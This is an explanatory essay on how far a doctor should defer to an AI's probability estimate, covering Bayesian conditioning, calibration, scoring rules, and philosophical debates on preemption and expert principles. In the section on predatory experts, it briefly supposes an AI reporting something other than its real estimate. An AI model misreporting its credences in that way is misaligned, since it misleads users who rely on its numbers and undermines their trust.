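# How far to defer to an AI's probability estimate: Bayesian expert principles and opinion pooling

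## Probabilities, experts and three ways to respond to an AI's estimate

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies degrees of belief and the rules they should follow. Some of these rules concern other people's opinions. When a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, for example, a listener who cannot redo the forecast has to decide how confident to be. Philosophers call a rule for that decision an expert principle, or a deference principle. Statisticians study the related problem of how to merge several people's probabilities into one, which they call opinion pooling. Both areas of research are relevant to AI systems that give a probability for a claim without any reasoning that a user could check.

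A doctor wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia. Half of the patients who come to her with similar complaints have it, so she starts with a probability of 0.50. The patient's history raises her estimate to 0.80. Then an AI whose only input was the chest scan reports 0.30. The doctor has not yet looked at the scan, and she cannot see how the AI reached its estimate.

The case is close to real practice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and an algorithm that outputs probabilities from the chest X-ray alone. Radiologists usually also have the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which are hard to collect for training an AI because of privacy law and logistics. This information can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch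 on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, and cancer is more likely without a cough. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when Agarwal and colleagues gave them the patient's history.

The doctor could now respond in three ways. She could adopt 0.30, reasoning that the AI is better at this than she is. (Philosophers who defend a version of this for human authorities call it preemption, because the authority's verdict replaces her own reasons.) She could stay at 0.80, reasoning that a number she cannot check gives her no reason to move. Or she could treat the report as one more piece of evidence and let it shift her credence by some amount, which is partial deference. The third response is incomplete until someone specifies the amount, and splitting the difference at 0.55 is only a guess. Under assumptions stated in the next few pages,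 the right figure is about 0.63.

### Credence, conditioning and odds

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credences have to fit together. For example, a person's credences in a claim and in its negation must sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses bets to illustrate why. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets cost $105 in total and exactly one of them returns $100, so this person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

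A conditional credence is the credence one has in a claim H on the supposition that some evidence E is true:

$$Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(H \text{ and } E)}{Cr(E)}$$

Conditioning means that after learning E, one adopts the conditional credence one had when only supposing E. Suppose that of 1,000 patients like the doctor's, 500 have pneumonia, and that a history like this one turns up in 200 of those 500 and in 50 of the other 500. When the doctor learns the history, she sets aside the 750 patients without it. Of the 250 left, 200 have pneumonia, so her credence that her patient has it is 0.80.

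The same calculation is quicker in odds, which are p divided by 1 − p. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1, and 0.80 is odds of 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The history appears in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' theorem then reduces to one multiplication:

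new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the doctor's prior odds of 1, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 4, give posterior odds of 4, or a credence of 0.80 again. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports pneumonia, whatever the doctor's prior credence. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the same history would raise her odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a credence of 0.31.

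Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.80 has +1.39 and 0.30 has −0.85. A piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever one begins, although the change in probability depends on the starting point. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.80, but it raises 0.80 only to 0.94.

### When two correct figures disagree

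To use the AI's report in this way, the doctor also needs its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the AI outputs 0.30 for patients with pneumonia divided by the rate for patients without it. Suppose the AI gives that figure to 200 of the 1,000 patients, and 60 of them turn out to have the disease. Then 12% of the pneumonia patients receive a 0.30, against 28% of the others, and the likelihood ratio is 12/28, or about 0.43. The report is therefore fairly modest evidence against pneumonia.

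Both estimates are correct so far, since 80% of patients with this history have pneumonia and 30% of patients with this sort of scan do. The doctor's patient belongs to both groups, so she wants to know how common pneumonia is among patients who have both the history and the scan. She can work this out if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the outcome. This means that among patients with pneumonia, those with this history are as likely as the rest to receive a 0.30 from the AI, and that the same holds among patients without pneumonia. The overlap then contains 12% of the 200 patients with this history who have pneumonia, which is 24, and 28% of the 50 who don't, which is 14. The probability of pneumonia is therefore 24 out of 38, or 0.63. Equivalently, multiplying the odds from the history, 4, by 12/28, or about 0.43, gives odds of 1.71.

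The definition requires the history and the report to be independent only given the outcome. Across all 1,000 patients the two are related, as they should be if both are any good as guides to the disease. Both occur in 38 patients, whereas we would expect 50 if the two were independent. The condition rules out any connection beyond their shared link to the disease.

Without the condition, the three figures 0.5, 0.80 and 0.30 put almost no limit on the right credence. All 60 pneumonia patients with this AI report could also have the history while none of the 140 others do, and then the right credence is 1. The reverse is also possible, and then it is 0. Real cases are less extreme, but dependence is common and easy to miss. Suppose a colleague reads the same history notes and also announces 0.80. Multiplying the two ratios would take the doctor to odds of 16, a credence of 0.94, although nobody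 has learned anything new about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues point to the same danger in radiology, where a radiologist who has looked at the X-ray may be relying on features that the AI has already used.

### Calibration and the power to tell cases apart

Of the patients to whom the AI in the example gives a probability of 0.30, exactly 30% have pneumonia. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every x, a fraction x of the claims it gives probability x turn out to be true. Calibration is much weaker evidence that a forecaster is trustworthy than it seems.

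*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. A forecaster is calibrated if the probability it gives to each case is the true frequency in that case's group. With very fine groups, this amounts to making the best prediction the available information allows, while with a single group containing everybody, it amounts to reporting the base rate every time. An AI that answered 0.5 for every one of the doctor's patients would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to her. It gives the same answer whether or not the patient is ill, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Conditioning on that report correctly leaves her at 0.80, whereas adopting it would take her back to 0.5 and ignore the patient's history.

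*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits this point to work by DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid from around 1980, and illustrates it with a weather forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 0.5. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomised strategies can achieve calibration over a run of forecasts with no knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes, so a forecaster need not even know the base rate.

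The base-rate forecaster cannot tell cases apart. The Brier score measures both this ability and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) use the fact that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each reported probability and how often the claim is true when the forecaster reports it. The refinement score measures how mixed the cases are that receive the same report. A group in which a fraction q have the disease contributes q(1 − q), which is zero if the cases are all alike and highest, at 0.25, if they split evenly.

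A forecaster can be good at one of the two parts without being good at the other, as three hypothetical forecasters show. Half of each forecaster's patients have pneumonia. The second and third forecasters sort their patients equally well, into one group where 90% have pneumonia and another where 10% do.

| Forecaster | Reports | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
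| Base rate only | 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sharp but timid | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The timid forecaster is badly calibrated but still does better than the base-rate one. Its fault is also easier to correct, because anyone who knows its record can read 0.6 as 0.9, whereas relabelling a constant 0.5 cannot make it informative. Foster and Hart therefore recommend the Brier score over the calibration score as a test of expertise.

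The timid forecaster also shows why the doctor cannot take a reported number at face value. It reports 0.6 nine times as often for patients with pneumonia as for those without. If the report is conditionally independent of the history, it should raise her odds from 4 to 36, and so her credence from 0.8 to 0.97, even though the reported 0.6 is lower than the credence she started with.

All such scores require known outcomes, which can be hard to obtain in medicine. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted a condition as present when the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists exceeded 0.5. Their accuracy results therefore measure agreement with that panel.

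The Brier score belongs to the family of proper scoring rules, on which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real credence. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes y and reports x expects a penalty of

$$y(1-x)^2 + (1-y)x^2 = y(1-y) + (x-y)^2$$

and the only part under their control, (x − y)², is smallest when x = y. Plenty of natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a doctor who believed 0.80 would expect to lose 0.32 by saying so and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the general version, and adds that the shortfall from reporting x when one believes y also measures what it was worth to learn whatever moved one from x to y. On the Brier score, the history that took the doctor from 0.5 to 0.80 was worth 0.3², or 0.09.

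The wrong incentives can badly distort experts' reports. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), as described in the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), studied experts who compete for weight in a combined forecast. They found that an expert may report a probability of zero for an outcome he thinks is possible.

### Expert principles, and what the doctor has to do

An expert principle sets the credence one should have in a claim on the supposition that a given expert has a given credence in it. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) describes such principles as specifying what it means to defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with objective chance, treated as a kind of expert: on the supposition that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, one's credence in heads should be 0.5, unless one also has information about how the toss came out. Reflection applies the same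 matching rule to other experts, and Total Trust is a weaker, related principle. The exception for extra information makes the doctor's case hard. Before she read the history, her credence in pneumonia on the supposition that the AI reports 0.30 was 0.30, so matching it was correct. After she has read the history, that conditional credence is 0.63. The AI is as good as before, but she now has private evidence, meaning evidence that the AI lacks.

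That 0.63 rests on assumptions that a real doctor would have to check, and checking them gives her a rough order of work:

1. Find the shared evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if her credence and the AI's do not draw on the same facts, and it stops being safe once she has studied the scan.
2. Judge the AI's accuracy, including its power to tell ill patients from healthy ones among patients like hers.
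3. Correct its number, if its 0.30s do not come true 30% of the time.
4. Combine the corrected number with her own credence, by a rule that suits the evidence each of them has.
5. Decide whether to hand over. In some cases her own contribution will be so small, or so likely to do harm, that she does better to adopt the AI's figure outright.

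## The case for letting the AI's answer replace your own reasoning

To drop her 0.80 and adopt the AI's 0.30, the doctor would need a reason to set aside what she knows about the patient. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has given the best-known argument that people sometimes have such a reason. Under her preemption thesis, when people recognise someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief gives them a reason to believe the same thing. This reason replaces any others they have, instead of being added to them or weighed against them.

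Zagzebski adapted this view from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She illustrates it with a driver at a red light, an example Lackey retells in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket. She can still list those considerations, but they don't affect what she does. In the same way, a patient who defers to a physician keeps her own ideas about her illness but doesn't use them to form her belief. In technical terms, the physician's verdict screens off her own ideas.

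Zagzebski offers two tests for when to let an authority's belief replace your own reasoning, and both rely on your own honest judgment. The first is whether you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out yourself. The second is whether a belief you take from the authority is more likely to survive your later reflection than one you work out yourself.

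### The track-record argument

Raz argued for preemption by comparing rates of error. Suppose someone knows that, over a range of cases, an authority is wrong less often than she is. She could form her own judgment and then give the authority's view extra weight whenever they disagree. When the extra weight changes her verdict, she errs at the authority's rate, but when it doesn't, she errs at her own higher rate. So if she still overrules the authority some of the time, she will do worse than it does, and she can match it only by letting its judgment replace hers. Raz assumes that she has no other relevant information.

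Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

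In a simpler version of the problem, the doctor and the AI each give a verdict of pneumonia or no pneumonia on 1,000 patients, half of whom have it. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, for both ill and healthy patients. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is right 70% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Patients | AI right | Correct credence in the AI's verdict |
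|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 660 | 630 | 0.95 |
| They disagree | 340 | 270 | 0.79 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

If she needs only a verdict, Raz is right, because the AI's answer is more likely than hers to be correct in both groups. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen without any special insight, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 900 to 800.

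But 0.90 is the wrong credence in both groups, because it is the average over all 1,000 patients and the doctor also knows whether she and the AI agree. Suppose she can skip a further test only if the diagnosis is at least 85% likely to be right. If she always adopts 0.90, she skips the test for everyone, including 340 patients for whom the correct figure is 0.79. A threshold of 0.85 makes sense if skipping the test does about 5.7 times as much harm when the diagnosis is wrong as it does good when the diagnosis is right. Counting each right diagnosis without the test as a gain of 1, skipping the test for everyone is worth about 333, and skipping it only when she and the AI agree is worth 460.

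The difference in average accuracy is smaller. The doctor's Brier score is 0.090 if she always reports 0.90 for the AI's verdict, and 0.084 if she reports 0.95 or 0.79 as appropriate. A doctor who preempts therefore loses only a little overall, and her losses come in decisions whose threshold lies between 0.79 and 0.95.

All of these figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the doctor makes all 100 of the AI's mistakes and 200 more of her own. The two now agree on 800 patients, and the AI is right about 700 of them, or 87.5%. They disagree on the other 200, and the AI is right about every one, so disagreement should make her more confident in the AI. The 0.90 figure is correct both when they agree and when they disagree if her verdict matches the AI's for 75% of the patients the AI gets right and 75% of those it gets wrong. Her verdict then adds no information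 to the AI's, which is what screening off means in terms of probability. If Raz's argument is to fix a credence as well as a choice between answers, his assumption that there is no other relevant information has to cover the person's own verdict too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this reasoning to the extreme case of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states the heuristic, its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. With a large enough gap in ability, the human's own opinion has little effect on the correct credence. If the AI in the example were right 99.9% of the time and the doctor still 70%, with independent errors, the correct credence in the AI's verdict would be 0.9996 when they agree and 0.998 when they don't. That difference would change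 few decisions, but the doctor would need good grounds for the 99.9% figure.

### Can a weaker reasoner improve on a stronger one?

Lackey rejects preemption and defends the total evidence view, which always treats an expert's testimony as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She points out that a person could follow an authority every time without preempting, by giving its verdict enough weight to exceed all their other evidence. The doctor in the example does this if she conditions on both her own diagnosis and the AI's. She accepts the AI's diagnosis for all 1,000 patients, but her own still affects how confident she is.

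Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that this works for plain belief but fails for credence. If the layperson's own evidence has any weight, it will pull her credence at least slightly away from the authority's. She then irrationally holds a credence that she has reason to think is less accurate than the authority's, which she could have adopted. The argument comes from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption. It is a good argument when the authority has already considered the layperson's evidence and is better at assessing it. But when the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, the argument's key premise is false, because the credences she gets by moving away from 0.90 are more accurate.

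Constantin and Grundmann's thesis also allows the doctor to use the patient's history. In Hexsel's formulation, learning the authority's credence screens off the layperson's evidence from within the authority's field, unless she has reason to believe that the authority ignored that evidence. The doctor has such a reason because she knows that the AI never saw the history.

Lackey also proposes policies that she thinks would beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. This helps only if one is more accurate than the authority in those cases. Suppose the doctor feels certain about 100 of the 1,000 patients and is right about 97 of them, while the AI is right about 90. Overruling the AI then raises the total of correct diagnoses from 900 to 907. If she is right about only 70 of them, the same rate as for her other patients, the policy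 lowers the total to 880. Hexsel, following Grundmann, expects the second outcome because laypeople are often certain of things that are false, often because they know too little about the field to see the difficulty.

Arnon Keren, who defends a form of preemption, proposed instead that you suspend judgment in some of the cases where you and the authority disagree. If the doctor does so in all 340, she makes 30 errors instead of 100, but she also gives up 270 correct diagnoses. If suspending judgment means a credence of 0.5, she also becomes less accurate on those patients, with an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.17 if she adopted the AI's 0.90.

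Bokros (2021) proposed scoring the options in this way, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) cites her model in support of the total evidence view. Bokros treats preemption as complete deference, in which a person adopts the authority's credence whatever her own credence was before. Bokros defines an authority as anyone whom the person judges to have higher expected accuracy on the claim than the person would have alone. The track-record argument then has two premises: a person who defers completely has the same expected accuracy as the authority, and a person who doesn't has lower expected accuracy. Bokros accepts the first premise and devotes most of her paper to the second.

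Her answer to Lackey is that someone who can reliably pick out an authority's mistakes on certain claims is better placed to judge those claims, so it was never an authority for that person on them. This explains the 100 patients about whom the doctor was rightly certain, but not the 340 disagreements. In those cases the doctor can't identify a single mistake, yet she becomes more accurate by becoming less confident.

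Bokros accepts one kind of exception. For example, an amateur detective may disagree with a chief inspector about who committed a murder, and have a clue that he knows the police lack. Even if the inspector's opinion is more accurate than his, he would do better to adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the clue. Bokros expects such cases to be very rare, since the amateur must be able to judge how much the clue matters as well as the inspector could. But Bokros was writing about human experts, who tend to have seen most of what a layperson has seen. With medical AI, it is normal for one side to have evidence that the other lacks, as in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

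Bokros's second amendment is that nobody should be completely sure that an authority is better placed to judge than they are, and any doubt means their own credence should have some influence on the result. She therefore concludes that the total evidence view is correct in the great majority of cases, and that preemption is correct only for someone who has no doubt that the authority is better placed. She adds that when a layperson consults a real expert, the layperson's own opinion should usually make almost no difference.

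### Outrageous verdicts, corrupt authorities and lost grounds

Preemption faces a difficulty when the authority says something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She replies that you trust your belief that nobody should take so many pills more than you trust your belief that the physician is a good guide to your health, so the physician stops being an authority for you. Lackey objects that making this comparison is itself weighing evidence. She also asks how the advice could strike a patient as absurd if the physician's word had screened off everything else the patient knew about pills.

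Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* compares expert testimony to learning that some red-looking objects are under a red lamp. The news doesn't show that the objects aren't red, but it makes their appearance useless as evidence of their colour. Expert testimony screens off a layperson's reasons in the same way, but only those that belong to the expert's field. Laypeople can still rely on general knowledge, such as the arithmetic that shows 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.

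Some absurd-sounding verdicts will get past this filter, and Grundmann thinks people should accept them. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess almost nothing. Likewise, a beginner in logic should believe an instructor who says an argument is valid, even if it seems obviously invalid to the beginner. A person's feeling that a claim is absurd is weak evidence against it in a field where their feelings have no record of being right.

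Bokros treats the pills as a question of which belief to give up. As she reads the requirement, you must defer *if* you judge someone to be superior on a claim, so you can also satisfy it by withdrawing that judgment. She suggests comparing the probabilities of the two beliefs. A patient might be 99% sure that her physician is a better judge than she is on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that she shouldn't take 4,000 pills an hour, so she should give up the belief about her physician. That seems right, but Lackey also has a point, because a person who checks each verdict against her own credence before accepting it hasn't fully screened that credence off. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) treats the same tension, between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority, as a challenge that still needs an answer.

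Lackey's next objection concerns corrupt communities. A woman raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their teachings will survive her reflection, since the group supplied the beliefs she reflects with. Her deference is then rational by Zagzebski's second test. Hexsel's definition of an authority, most of which comes from Constantin and Grundmann, avoids this result. It requires an expert to have a substantial number of true beliefs because of special competence, and the layperson to have good reason to think so. The group's leaders don't meet this definition. But a member has little chance of discovering this from inside the group, so the definition answers the objection to the theory but gives the member little practical help.

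Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) adds a harder case, an expert who abuses his position. In the version that Hexsel discusses, a gynaecologist assaults a patient while assuring her that the procedure is standard. Standard procedure is within his field, so the thesis seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that it doesn't, because she should match what the doctor really believes, and a liar's assurance doesn't reveal that. This reply saves the thesis but makes it harder to use, and the same difficulty arises with AI. Bostrom's principle recommends deferring to a superintelligence's *beliefs*, but people will have only its output. If the AI reports something other than its best estimate, deferring to that report won't give them the accuracy that justified deferring.

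Relying entirely on an authority also becomes a problem if a person later loses faith in it, because she has missed years of chances to collect evidence and hear opposing views. Lackey expects the result to be an epistemic catastrophe. Other critics, including Christoph Jäger, object that a person who gives up her own grounds for a belief also loses her understanding of it. Defenders of preemption can answer that she can still go back to her screened-off reasons. This is true of reasons she already had, but not of reasons she never collected. Accuracy scores don't settle the matter, since they count understanding only where it makes later beliefs more accurate, and Bokros acknowledges that she leaves understanding out.

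Grundmann (2026) defends preemption at book length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* and responds to the ten most common challenges. He bases his defence on higher-order defeat, which is roughly the idea that an expert's testimony gives laypeople reason to distrust their own handling of the evidence.

### Artificial authorities

All of this concerns human authorities. Rico Hauswald asked in 2025 whether an AI could be one, and Lange thinks some AI systems might qualify. Lange starts from Jäger's definition, which requires that an authority be in a much better position than the user on some subject and be able and prepared to help, and that the user correctly believe this. If authority mainly requires being better placed and reliable, an AI can have it without having beliefs or intentions.

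Others disagree. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility or be accountable. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. They allow it at most a weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* argues that the habit of revising concepts such as testimony to fit AI does little to answer the important questions.

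For someone deciding only what credence to hold, the dispute over responsibility matters less than it seems. A thermometer can't take responsibility for anything, but its reading still has a likelihood ratio. The track-record argument also depends only on how often an authority is right, so if it works for a physician, it works for a machine with the same record. Responsibility matters more for the separate question of who should answer for a decision.

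Lange rejects what he calls AI Preemptionism because he thinks the classic objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. An AI's general success may lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, even when it hasn't. AI systems can also shape what people see and read, often invisibly, so a corrupt environment is harder to notice from the inside than a corrupt community. They show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user of a mistake. Others can partly reconstruct a human expert's reasons from the framework she works in, but an opaque system gives only an answer, so a doctor who defers to it gives up her own grounds and gets no new ones.

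The first and last of these worries apply directly to the doctor with the scan. The worry about hesitation is weaker in her case, because a reported probability of 0.55 for one patient indicates more doubt than 0.99 for another. How much that helps depends on whether the probabilities are calibrated.

Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, he says, a user should withhold or revisit her deference in any of four situations:

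1. The claim lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user defers to the AI.

Lange claims several advantages for this view. Experts keep their skills because they have to stay alert for the four situations. There is also a reason unrelated to ethics for keeping humans in control, since someone has to notice when one of those situations applies. The view also explains why it can be reasonable to distrust an unproven system. He thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for being an authority, although narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. The first two advantages depend on people in this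 role catching the AI's errors, which experiments would have to test.

It is hard to say how far Lange has moved from preemption, because his rule has the user take the AI's answer unless one of four conditions holds. When none does, she uses her own reasons only to check whether she should defer, and they have no effect on what she ends up believing. Constantin and Grundmann would accept that. Their thesis already applies only within the authority's field, which is close to Lange's first condition, and their exception for evidence that the authority ignored is nearly the same as his fourth. Lange describes the AI's output as something to integrate with one's own reasoning, and he calls the result partial aggregation. But under the rule as he states it, the user either defers or doesn't, so it is better described as preemption with a list of exceptions.

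An all-or-nothing rule for deferring gives poor guidance in the 90/70 case. If the doctor bases her verdicts on histories that the AI never saw, the fourth condition holds for all 1,000 patients, including the 660 on whom she and the AI agree. She would then have to withhold or revisit her deference for every patient, even though the AI's verdict is always more likely to be right than wrong. If she bases her verdicts on the same scans, it may be that none of the conditions hold, and she adopts 0.90 for everyone. That probability is correct if her reading is a noisier version of the AI's, but not if she and the AI make unrelated mistakes.

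The original patient, with 0.80 from the history and 0.30 from the scan, also falls under the fourth condition. Lange suggests that the user either give the AI the missing information and ask again, or weigh her own reasoning against its conclusion. The first option works well when the AI can accept the information, but an AI that reads only images can't. The doctor therefore has to take the second. Under Lange's rule she wouldn't simply adopt the AI's 0.30, but he gives no way to calculate the combined estimate of 0.63.

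## Finding out which evidence you and the AI share

The last of Lange's conditions is that the doctor has reasons the AI did not consider, and she can't apply it until she knows what the AI did consider. Bayesian expert principles make that condition precise. Under each one, you can match an expert's credence as long as you have no evidence of a certain kind, but that kind is hard to describe.

### Evidence that an expert has already used

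The best-known principle concerns objective chance, the probability that an event has in the world itself, whatever anyone believes about it. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), called it the Principal Principle. Let C be the credences that someone could reasonably hold before learning anything, and let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. Then, for any evidence E that is admissible at that time and compatible with X,

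$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x$$

Lewis introduces this with the example of a coin that someone will toss at noon. Suppose you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Then you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that coins just like it land heads about 90% of the time. If you remain sure about the chance, your credence in heads should stay at 50%, because the old tosses are evidence about the next one only because they are evidence about the chance. That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You still think the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be close to 100%.

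The old tosses are admissible evidence, but the witness's report is not. Lewis doesn't define admissibility, but he describes admissible evidence as the kind that affects your credence in an outcome only through your credence about its chance. Information about the past is generally admissible, because the chance at noon already reflects everything that happened before noon. Inadmissible evidence would therefore have to include information about the future.

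An AI's probability reflects only its inputs. The doctor can therefore have inadmissible evidence without having information from the future, just by reading a page of notes that nobody gave the AI.

Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, as he first stated it in 1984, puts your own future self in the place of chance. If P₀ stands for your credences now and Pₜ for your credences at some later time, then

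$$P_0(A \mid P_t(A) = x) = x$$

Before the doctor reads the patient's history, her credence that the patient has pneumonia is 0.50. A quarter of her patients have the kind of history that would raise it to 0.80. If this patient doesn't, her credence will fall to 0.40, since 300 of the other 750 patients have pneumonia. Conditional on her later credence being 0.80, her present credence should also be 0.80, and the same holds for 0.40. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, and it does: 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50.

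The principle has obvious exceptions. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgment would fail when he heard the sirens. Someone who expects to feel sure, after six drinks, that she can drive home safely shouldn't be sure of it now. If the doctor will have forgotten the history by tomorrow, tomorrow's credence is also a poor guide for today. A future self deserves deference if it still has your present evidence and handles it competently, and an AI must meet the same two conditions.

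Haim Gaifman generalised the idea in 1988. He defined an expert as someone whose probability you would adopt on the "mere knowledge" of what it is (quoted in Roussos 2020, *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*). That is, your credence in A, given that the expert's credence in A is n, is n. Roussos notes that this definition does little to help you find out who the experts are. It describes how you defer to someone once you have decided that they deserve it.

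How much of the expert's opinion you learn also matters. Gaifman found a case in which you should match the expert if you learn its credence in any single claim, but not if you learn all its credences. You think three possibilities, 1, 2 and 3, are equally likely. Whichever one is true, the expert splits its credence equally between that one and the next (2 comes after 1, 3 after 2, and 1 after 3). If you learn only that its credence in "1 or 2" is 0.5, you can rule out possibility 1, where it would have been certain of "1 or 2". Possibilities 2 and 3 remain equally likely, so your own credence in "1 or 2" is also 0.5. But if you learn all the expert's credences, you can work out which possibility is true. You should then be certain of it, although the expert's credence in it is only 0.5.

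Gallow (2023) proves in *Local and global deference* that the two forms of deference differ only in cycles of this sort. Adding an irrelevant coin toss to the example makes even the claim-by-claim match impossible. For practical purposes, then, a rule about the one number the doctor sees is equivalent to a rule about all of the AI's credences.

Gallow also extends Lewis's exception from chance to other experts. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if you should still defer to the expert after learning it. He argues that anything that might be the expert's total evidence should normally count as admissible, since it would be odd to trust an expert only until you found out what evidence it had. An AI that reads only scans could not have the patient's history as evidence, so this argument does not show that the history is admissible.

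### Better informed, or better at weighing evidence

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. You defer to a database expert because it has more information than you do, and to an analyst expert because it is better than you at judging how strongly one claim supports another, even if it knows less about the case.

You can adopt a database expert's credence as it stands, because that credence already takes your evidence into account. Doing the same with an analyst expert could waste what you know. Suppose you ring an accountant who has never seen your papers. Her credence that you owe tax reflects people in general, and what you want from her is her credence given your income and expenses. So for an analyst expert with credences P, and evidence E of your own, the principle becomes

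$$Cr(H \mid \text{the expert's credences are } P, \text{ and } E) = P(H \mid E)$$

This formula also covers database experts. A database expert is already certain of E, so conditioning on E changes nothing, and P(H | E) equals P(H).

The doctor's AI has something of both kinds. It has analysed a scan she hasn't looked at, and it may have trained on more scans than she will see in her career. But it doesn't have all her evidence, so she can't treat it as a database expert.

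A short proof, called Information Deference, shows why having more information can be enough to justify full deference. Suppose the doctor and the AI began with the same prior, Pr, and both update by conditioning. The doctor's evidence is E. The AI's evidence, F, includes all of hers, so F can't be true unless E is.

1. The AI has conditioned on F, so its credence in pneumonia is Pr(H | F).
2. If the doctor learned what evidence the AI has, she would add F to her own evidence, and her credence would become Pr(H | E and F).
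3. Since F already includes E, "E and F" says no more than F. Her credence would be Pr(H | F), the same as the AI's.
4. In fact she learns only the AI's number, x, and many different bodies of evidence could have produced it. But she would be at x under every one of them, and an average of x's is x. Conditioning on the report therefore takes her to x.

Step 2 assumes that learning that the AI has F gives the doctor no evidence beyond F itself. But suppose the ward sends only its sickest patients for a scan, and the AI's figures don't account for this. Then the existence of a report is already evidence of pneumonia, and the AI has not used it.

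The proof applied to the doctor before she read the history, because the AI had all her evidence and the scan as well. Once she has read the history, step 3 fails because the AI's evidence no longer includes all of hers. She is left with Pr(H | E and F), the AI's credence conditional on the history. This is the general form of Bokros's advice to the amateur detective.

Having evidence that the AI lacks does not always make a difference. If the doctor had seen only a blurred printout of the same scan, she could still adopt the AI's number, because the printout would add nothing to the original image. She has to ask whether her evidence still bears on the diagnosis once she takes the AI's evidence into account.

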